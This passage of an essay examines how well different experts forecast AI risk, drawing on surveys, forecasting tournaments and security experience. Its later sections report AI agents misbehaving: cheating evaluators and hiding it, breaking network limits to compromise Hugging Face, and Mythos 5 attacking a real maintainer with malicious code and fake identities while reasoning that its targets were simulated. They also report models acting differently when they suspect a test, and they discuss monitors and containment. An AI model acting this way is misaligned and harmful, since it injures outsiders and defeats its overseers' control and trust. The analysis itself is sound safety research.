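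Even a real correlation might have been hard to detect. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and the noise pulls a correlation toward zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(A × B)

- A is the reliability of the accuracy scores, from 0 to 1. It would be 1 if a fresh set of questions ranked everyone in the same order.
- B is the reliability of the risk estimates. It would be 1 if people gave consistent answers when asked again.

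If A were 0.4 and B were 0.8, which are invented but plausible values, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.17. With 169 participants, a correlation within about 0.15 of zero is hard to tell from chance, and fewer people answered some questions. The participants were also mostly good forecasters, and a study that compares people of similar skill may miss a correlation that would be obvious in the general population.

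The accuracy score also covered a mixture of subjects. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a participant could have earned a good score on nuclear weapons and energy prices while being badly wrong about language models. Testing whether accuracy about AI goes with a particular view of AI risk would require many more AI questions. The AI Digest's survey had a larger share of AI questions and also found that people with very different long-term expectations did about equally well. But it compared people who expected human-level machines early with people who expected them late, not people who were worried about AI with people who weren't.

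Predicting a benchmark score mostly requires knowing the trend and judging whether it will continue, while the chance of catastrophe also depends on how AI systems, their owners and governments would behave. A technical expert's better record on the trend is therefore good evidence that they can judge when powerful AI will arrive, but only weak evidence that they can predict that behavior.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. These questions will test whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over about eight. The 2022 forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 will still be 70 years from their deadline.

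## Machine learning researchers and AI risk specialists: whose judgment is distorted?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes, so people look for reasons to think that either machine learning researchers or risk specialists are biased. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), 55% of the researchers who answered the question thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many specialists think researchers are calm because they have never studied the arguments about risk. Their critics reply that specialists are worried because the career attracts people who already were.

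### A test of what researchers know

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for evidence that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk do not know the arguments about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) answered. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

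The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those least familiar with the safety terms were the least concerned.

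One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims. An AI told to keep a warehouse stocked and an AI told to prove theorems would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. A system might therefore resist shutdown even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew no more. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, when that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.

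Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

A handful of people could have produced most of that correlation. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Their average ratings of the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. Suppose familiarity made no difference among the safety researchers or among everyone else. The gap between the two groups would still create a correlation:

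r = p(1 − p) · a · b / (s · t)

- p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, about 0.08.
- a is how much better they know the term, perhaps 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4.
- b is the difference in how far they agree that people overstate the risks, about −1.7 points.
- s and t are the standard deviations of familiarity and agreement in the whole sample, about 1.3 and 1.2.

The result is about −0.18. The values of a and s are rough estimates from Field's percentages, but they suggest the survey may mainly have found that safety researchers know the vocabulary of their field and worry about its subject.

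Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea. The table shows average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
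| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and people in industry expected self-preservation drives almost as much as safety researchers did, although most of them barely knew the term for the theory that predicts such drives. The groups disagreed far more about whether people could still switch an AI system off, which is partly a question about companies and security that can't be answered from a machine learning textbook.

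The vocabulary test also gave an odd result for a machine learning term. 43% of Field's respondents said they had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most machine learning researchers do roughly this all day. The safety researchers knew somewhat less machine learning than the others, especially the more difficult concepts, but unfamiliarity with a term or two doesn't show that they don't understand how models work.

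Field also tried to change respondents' minds by randomly assigning them one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. If researchers were calm only because they had not encountered the arguments, the warnings should have had more effect. But each text took less than five minutes to read and reached only about 22 of the people who continued with the survey, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

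The 2023 adversarial collaboration provides stronger evidence that knowing the arguments is not enough to persuade people, since the sceptics studied them for weeks and hardly changed their views. Most of them were superforecasters, however, and machine learning researchers might have responded differently.

### What thousands of researchers answered

Katja Grace and her team ran ESPAI on a much larger scale. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. About 15%, or 2,778 people, responded.

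The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts reports that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the same as everyone else. If ignorance made researchers calm, this group's estimates should have been lower. The result also makes it unlikely that a few committed campaigners pushed up the median.

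But respondents who had thought more about AI risks did give higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Both findings can be true because people tend to give round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% even if one has many more members at 20% or 30%. The higher estimates don't show that thinking about the arguments makes people worried, since people who were already worried may spend more time on them.

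Researchers also accepted some of the arguments when they saw them. Grace's team gave respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a very capable AI would follow people's instructions literally, even when the result was not what they wanted. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems. The survey also listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not. That trait is a major part of the specialists' case, so many researchers probably doubt a particular step in the argument rather than the whole subject.

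The typical researcher and the typical specialist may disagree less than their most quoted colleagues do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has put the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun has put it below 1%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites group medians that are much closer together.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
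| Conference authors, 2019 | Extremely bad result of human-level AI | 2% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | Extremely bad result of human-level AI | 5% |
| AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Existential risk generalists in the XPT, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |

There were only 15 existential risk generalists, and the margins of error for the last two medians overlap widely. The XPT's experts were also unusually close to the effective altruism movement, which may have raised the AI experts' estimate. Still, estimates of 20% or more seem to come from a particularly worried part of the specialist community.

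### How the wording changes the answer

Grace's team gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

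The forecast dates also depend on the question format. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and their answers implied an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 34 years. The figure was 17 years for respondents who instead gave a year for each of several probabilities.

The public can be far more sensitive to wording. In work by the XPT's organizers, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two versions of the question, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers may be harder to sway because they are used to numbers, but their answers to the extinction question show that wording affects them too.

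A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threats were not the main worry of most of them (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is consistent with ESPAI, in which 86% thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, because a researcher can name misinformation as her main worry and still give extinction a 5% chance. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, so it is no better protected than ESPAI against bias in who answered.

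### The people who did not reply

Some researchers avoided ESPAI because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions emphasized extinction without specifying how it would happen (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). His complaint is hard to satisfy, since the version of the question that did name a cause produced a higher estimate.

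Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. Suppose it is, and that all of those people would have put the risk close to zero, while the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the whole population the share would be:

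0.58 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

The median would stay at 5%, as Grace expects. But if 17% of non-respondents had skipped the survey for this reason, the share giving at least 5% would drop just below half, and the median would fall below 5%. The finding that many researchers take the risk seriously would still hold, but the 5% median is less certain.

Grace's team also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part. Seniority made little difference to the risk estimates, so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably did not distort them much. The shortage of people in industry could matter more to readers who want to know what the builders of the most advanced systems think.

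Critics also point to ESPAI's funding from organizations linked to effective altruism. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

### Caution learned from the AI winters

Researchers have their own reasons to avoid predicting disaster. The field went through "AI winters", periods when AI had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. An academic who attended a meeting of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026 recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the academics there disliked speculating about the future. After the winters, researchers had learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions.

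This caution makes sense for someone applying for a grant or reviewing a paper. But researchers learned from the AI winters that overestimating progress does harm, and learned little about the harm of underestimating it. That could help to explain why the forecasts conference authors gave for mathematics in ESPAI's 2024 round were decades too late. The same academic writes that by 2026 it was very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would call out of reach anytime soon. Some expected AI to surpass people at every mental task before long but seemed to live much as before.

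Researchers may also have become more willing to slow down. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% said faster progress would, and the rest chose the current speed. In the London survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favor, according to Tech Brew (2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

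These surveys asked different people different questions, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. People might also want to slow AI down to protect jobs or give lawmakers more time, so majority support for slowing down does not show that most people expect a catastrophe. It does make it harder to describe worry about AI as confined to a small group of specialists.

### How a worried profession forms

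Self-selection can create a consensus without anyone learning anything. Suppose 10,000 researchers consider moving into AI safety, and 7,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 1% while 3,000 put it at 20%. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in ten of the second move, the new field has 370 members, 81% of whom put the risk at 20%. Among the researchers who stay behind, the share who say 20% falls only from 30% to 28%. Self-selection can therefore strongly distort opinion in a small field while hardly affecting a large one.

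Self-selection may also skew opinion among machine learning researchers, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build may never enter the field. Self-selection among AI risk specialists doesn't show that they are wrong. Doctors who study a new disease are probably more worried about it than other doctors, and some of them chose the subject because they understood the early evidence. An outsider can reasonably discount the specialists' median risk estimate because of self-selection, but still has to answer their arguments.

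Risk specialists' careers also depend on AI being dangerous. Someone who has spent ten years on AI takeover and concludes that the risk is negligible would lose their main claim to funding and some of their friends. An academic who has spent ten years improving language models faces a similar loss if she concludes that her work is dangerous. These incentives can distort the judgment of honest people, since people tend to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence.

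Risk specialists also read and cite one another, attend the same events and often depend on the same few funders. The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration gave great weight to the views of a few named researchers. If people's errors are correlated, a large group contains less information than its size suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that would be worth as much:

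effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A hundred risk specialists whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. If the errors of the 2,778 machine learning researchers who responded to ESPAI had a correlation of just 0.1, they would be worth about ten independent opinions. Nobody knows the real correlations, but people who learned from the same textbooks and follow the same news probably share some errors.

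Some specialists dislike how their community uses probabilities of doom. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the way people in Silicon Valley exchange them to trading baseball cards. It also points out that a high number can mean either that the world cannot prevent a catastrophe or that it could but won't. Listeners who assume that prevention is impossible may not try, which could help make the forecast come true.

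### Which predicted failures have appeared

Specialists get almost no feedback on their estimates of extinction risk, but they have described smaller failures that people can check. Before 2025, they had warned of all the possibilities in the table. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that the incidents at OpenAI happened between May and July 2026, during internal training and security tests.

| Predicted failure | Seen by late 2026? |
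|---|---|
| A model earns a high score without doing the task | Yes, repeatedly |
| A model hides its cheating | Yes: OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it |
| A model recognizes that it is in a test | Yes, increasingly often |
| Agents get past limits on their access | Yes: OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
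| Separate agents work together without permission | Partly: agents communicated across training or test runs that should have stayed separate |
| A system escapes human control for good | No: people stopped the 2026 incidents |
| AI improves itself faster than people can follow | No |

The specialists described several failures well before any model was capable of them, which is a good record for a field that critics often accuse of writing science fiction. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The 2026 incidents should at least make those respondents ask how quickly people would notice the bad behavior.

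But the record is weaker evidence of forecasting skill. Few of the warnings came with a date or a probability, so those that have not come true cannot yet count as mistakes. The failures so far are also mostly the milder ones, while specialists' high estimates depend on the last two rows.

Evidence helps settle a dispute only to the extent that the two sides expected different things. Suppose a worried specialist had given a 90% chance that models would be hiding their cheating by 2026, and a calm engineer who understood reward hacking had given 60%. The result favors the specialist by only 1.5 to 1. Many engineers could also explain the cheating while still seeing AI as a tool, since training had rewarded models for passing tests by any means that worked.

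The specialists behind the scenario *AI 2027* did commit to dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. At that pace, progress they had expected in 12 months would take 16. Their error was fairly small and in the opposite direction from that of most other forecasters, who expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They graded themselves, and the result depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions in February would have given 75% instead of 65%, but they considered that a worse measure and published the less flattering figure as their main result.

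### Can specialists recognize good safety research?

A field can correct its mistakes faster if its members can tell good work from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models agree with experts about which of two safety research proposals is better. For comparison, the researchers estimated that humans would match the experts' labels 77% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

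Suppose each person independently has the same chance q of picking the proposal that really is better. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives an accuracy, q, of about 87%, which would be respectable if the judgments were independent, but they probably aren't. If two specialists have learned to like the same kind of project, they will agree even when that kind of project leads nowhere, and their true accuracy could be much lower. For now, agreement mostly measures whether specialists share the same preferences. Measuring their accuracy would require funding both the proposals they like and the ones they don't, then seeing years later which had made AI systems safer.

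### What developers gain from their warnings

Some of the most serious warnings come from people who work for AI developers, such as Hubinger at Anthropic. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026 and said he shared fears about AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement. These people know the arguments and have access to the systems, but their companies earn money from AI.

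AI companies benefit when customers and investors think their systems are powerful. The Attack Surface, a newsletter whose author interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, acknowledges that the industry has a history of overpromising and every incentive to exaggerate. When a company warns that its next model could be dangerous, it also advertises how capable the model is. But it has reason to play down the danger when it wants to release the model or avoid a lawsuit. Outsiders should therefore be most suspicious of a company's large claims about what its systems will soon do and its reassurances about how safe they are today.

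AI company employees' warnings about the whole industry are hard to interpret. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, and said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This seems unlikely to be mere advertising, because limits on development could cost the signatories' employers a lot of money. But limits that applied to everyone might protect the companies already in the lead.

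Competitive pressure also explains why someone might call AI extremely dangerous and keep building it. An engineer who expects rivals to continue may believe that her resignation would change nothing. Her decision to stay is therefore weak evidence that she thinks the risk is small.

A company's sacrifices are often better evidence than its staff's statements. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The pause suggests that its managers took the break-in seriously, but responding to an incident after it happens requires much less foresight than judging the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

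## What security experience gets right and wrong

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and in that respect the failure was new. But security professionals have dealt with break-ins for decades, and much of their job is to think of attacks before anyone tries them. Their experience should therefore be more likely than any other profession's to prepare people for novel failure modes.

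### Looking for how things fail

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about "how things can be made to fail". His example is a toy ant farm that came with a card on which customers wrote the address where the company should mail the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier noticed that anyone could use the card to have live ants sent to a stranger.

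Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* argues that seemingly harmless failures deserve attention because an attacker can often combine several of them into a serious one. NASA's engineers, by contrast, came to accept damaged O-rings because the shuttle kept returning safely.

Good engineers also think about failure, as one of Schneier's readers pointed out. A bridge designer allows for storms, for example. But security professionals assume that a capable attacker will deliberately look for the weakest point. They also distrust any claim of safety that nobody has tried to break, and they try to limit the damage from any one failure, so that a clerk's stolen password does not open the vault.

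Security professionals also distrust claims of danger. Many want to see a working attack before they take a reported flaw seriously, since people can win attention by reporting flaws that nobody could exploit. A professional with this habit might reject both a developer's assurance that a model is safe and a risk specialist's warning that its successors could escape control.

Years of security work may not produce the security mindset. Schneier thinks it is far harder to teach than cryptography, and he has wondered how much of it is innate. Some of the apparent benefit of experience may therefore come from the kind of person who chooses the work.

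Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applied the idea to AI. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he distinguishes people who imagine attacks and block them one by one from people who look for a reason to think a system is safe even against attacks they have not imagined. The first group might guard a password file more closely, while the second would store only scrambled passwords, so that a thief who got the file could not simply read them.

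In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's security expert says that for a simple system, an ordinary worrier could look up the usual protections. The mindset matters most when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own protections, and a veteran's checklist helps least with such systems. If Yudkowsky is right, security experience is useful more for the habit of questioning assumptions than for the list of past attacks.

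### Attackers get better feedback than defenders

Someone who attacks computer systems for a living has nearly ideal conditions for learning, because the attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked. Defenders learn much less from a quiet year. *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, a reader's notes on Schneier's book *Beyond Fear*, gives the example of a house that has never been burgled. The owner can't tell whether nobody tried to break in or many people tried and failed. In a computer system, someone may also have broken in without anyone noticing.

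Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has a serious hole. If there is one, an attacker finds and uses it in 5% of years. After ten years without a break-in, the chance that the hole exists is:

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 37%

If the company would notice only half of all break-ins, the chance that a hole exists is 44%. If it instead hires testers who would find such a hole 80% of the time, and they find nothing, the chance falls to 17%. A defender can therefore learn more from a few weeks of testing than from ten years without a detected break-in.

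AI developers hire people to attack their models, but the benefit depends on how good the testers are. If there is a 50% chance that a model has a problem, and testers would find it only one time in five, a test that finds nothing lowers that chance to just 44%. A security firm can learn its testers' success rate from many similar systems, but nobody has a comparable rate for finding a dangerous tendency that has never appeared before.

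Quick feedback also makes attack skills easy to practice and score, for AI models as well as people. This may partly explain why models did so much better on Cybench than forecasters expected.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organizations. Anthropic confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its Mythos 5 model was responsible for nine of the ten, in 43 attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure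 the project's volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and investigators found no evidence of real harm.

The testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because they wanted to measure everything the models could do. They had also given the agents open internet access to download tools. UK AISI had judged this an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit the judgment quickly enough as models improved. Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. The institute relied on general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

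In some runs the testers had also set up the task wrongly, which gave the agent reason to think it could not succeed within the rules. But agents broke the rules even in runs where they had what they needed to succeed.

The testers had applied their usual security practices to their own computers by isolating the agents from the institute's other systems. No agent tried to break out in this exercise, but in a separate analysis of how models cheat on tests, UK AISI reports an attempt that could have succeeded if its infrastructure had not been built securely. The testers had not expected an agent to use its internet access against strangers. This looks like entrenchment, because they kept relying on a judgment that had been reasonable for weaker models but no longer was. However, time pressure could have had the same effect, and we can't tell from one incident which was responsible.

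The institute has since decided that someone must justify giving a model internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and more checks that each task is solvable. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected". Security professionals have long treated other untrusted software this way, and the testers mainly needed to apply the same principle to the model itself.

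### Where AI differs from other software

A developer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by locating the faulty code, changing it and repeating the attack to check the fix. This is much harder with a model, as the institute's researchers found when they tried to learn why Mythos 5 had attacked. During the incident, the model had described its human targets as simulated characters in the exercise. If this false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

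*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

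The researchers suspect that training favored finishing the task, and that alignment training affected the model's answers more than its actions. They call their evidence for these causes indirect because they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model. A security analyst asked to repair the fault would not know where to start.

The usual assumption that an attacker comes from outside the system also failed. Security professionals ask who would want to break into something and what they would gain. Nobody would have guessed that the testers' own tool would attack a volunteer's software project to finish a test at a government institute. The tool had no other known reason to target the project or its maintainer.

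Security testers can usually assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. A lock works the same way whether a locksmith or a burglar is picking it. But some malicious software stays inactive when it detects that someone is studying it, so a security analyst may be quicker than most people to suspect that a model is also hiding its usual behavior, though they still wouldn't know what that behavior is.

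Järviniemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
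| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's later models seem much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had reduced the problem or the later models had recognized the test. The exercise may have overstated the risk from GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had thought the targets were real.

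### Is there an adversary?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that security is a misleading guide to AI alignment because machine learning doesn't follow the rules of other kinds of engineering. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a network with little loss of performance, or join parts of different models without retraining them. Similar changes would ruin a rocket or an encryption method. Larger models also often learn faster and become more robust, whereas arbitrarily doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank would be a disaster. Pope concludes that people should be wary of bringing intuitions from any other field to machine learning.

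His more important argument is that training has no adversary. Attackers learn what gets through a defense, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none. But a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time stays that reliable, because nothing in the training process is looking for its weaknesses. A simple calculation supports his argument up to a point. If each of 500 different attacks has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. A developer who uses the method once has only a 1% chance of failure, though that would still be far too high if a failure could kill everyone.

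In the discussion of Pope's essay, a reader replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but maintained that the training process is not one. The reader accepted this, but added that training is still a search for whatever scores well. This qualification matters a lot because a search can find a weakness as surely as an attacker can, provided it makes enough attempts and keeps the ones that work. In CoastRunners, no adversary steered the boat, but training tried many courses and kept the one that exploited a gap in the rules.

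In *Security Mindset*, a post about lessons from software failures, a security practitioner who has attacked and defended systems since 2000 argues that this experience applies to AI. The first lesson is that alignment won't happen by accident, because a system won't be secure unless someone designs it to be. Pope's examples count against a strict version of this, since neural networks can survive having their layers swapped even though nobody designed them to. The practitioner doesn't claim that every security method carries over. In a comment on the post's section about *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, they accept that mathematical proofs could guarantee many of the security properties people want in software. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has managed to write one for "never harm anyone", as programmers can for the rule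 that one program must never read another's memory.

Pope also warned against deferring to veteran pessimists. Learning theorists once had good theoretical reasons to expect very large networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new, but they were wrong. A security professional who is sure that AI will fail because every other complex system has failed could be making the same kind of mistake.

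The incidents of 2026 have made security experience more relevant than it was when Pope wrote. He observed that users tried to get ChatGPT to break its rules, but that the model itself did not try to. Mythos 5 had no user urging it on. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it and other models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Defenders now have to plan for agents that keep looking for a way past defenses and find reasons to take it, although the finding does not show that the model was plotting against anyone. Pope's argument still has force for the choice of training methods, where the comparison with security remains mostly an analogy.

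### Models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published in October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat AI models as they treat powerful employees. He notes that engineers could trace the behavior of older software to a particular piece of code but cannot do this with models. He therefore sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and concentrates on containment. He says companies should limit what each model can reach, keep a tamper-proof record of what it does, and always be able to stop it mid-task. The controls should be outside the model. This applies the 1970s principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

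This usefully extends an existing category. Companies already know that a trusted employee can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, so they can see why a model's access should have limits without a theory of its motives. Tighter network controls and live monitoring could have stopped Mythos 5 sooner, whatever the reason for its behavior. Nadella has a commercial interest in the proposal because Microsoft sells software for managing access and security, but that does not make it wrong.

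Models differ from employees in ways that weaken the comparison. Fear of prison may deter an employee from stealing data, but it doesn't apply to a model. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same fault, unlike a group of employees, and they may help one another. In the institute's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

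Nadella wants companies to use several different models so that no important result depends on only one. That helps if the models fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the same issue for alignment techniques, which researchers increasingly combine because no single one guarantees safety. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails one time in ten:

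- If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%.
- If a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, the probability is about 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³, or 2%.

A modest shared weakness makes the combined defense about 20 times worse. Six of the eight models in the simulated scenarios sometimes tried to deliver malicious code, so switching developers would not necessarily remove the problem. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also make the same error as the model. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, one of the monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

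Nadella tells companies to assume that a model is compromised, which is a rule for designing systems and not an estimate of how often models are compromised. People who follow such rules every day could easily confuse the two when they estimate a probability for a survey. Schneier warned his own profession about this kind of thinking in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*. He said, "My nightmare scenario is that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios." He was answering a question that a conference moderator had asked a panel of security leaders, who described attacks on power grids and the financial system.

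It is hard to say how much this habit affects security professionals' estimates of AI risk. LEAP, for example, does not report their forecasts separately. Their training gives them good reason to ask what an AI agent could reach and who would notice if it went too far, but much less practice at judging how likely the worst case is.

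## What policy experience gets right and wrong

Government officials often have to act on a new danger before anyone understands it well, and many start by asking what it resembles. A precedent gives them something to work from when there is no base rate. But if they choose a misleading one, they may settle on a policy before they have looked closely at the danger.

### How an analogy shapes a decision

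In 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers debated whether to send large numbers of ground troops to South Vietnam, they often compared the decision with earlier crises. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that these comparisons helped determine what they chose. Sceptics think leaders mostly cite history to sell decisions they have already made, but Khong found from declassified documents and interviews with senior officials that Johnson and his advisers also used the comparisons in private, where they had no public to persuade.

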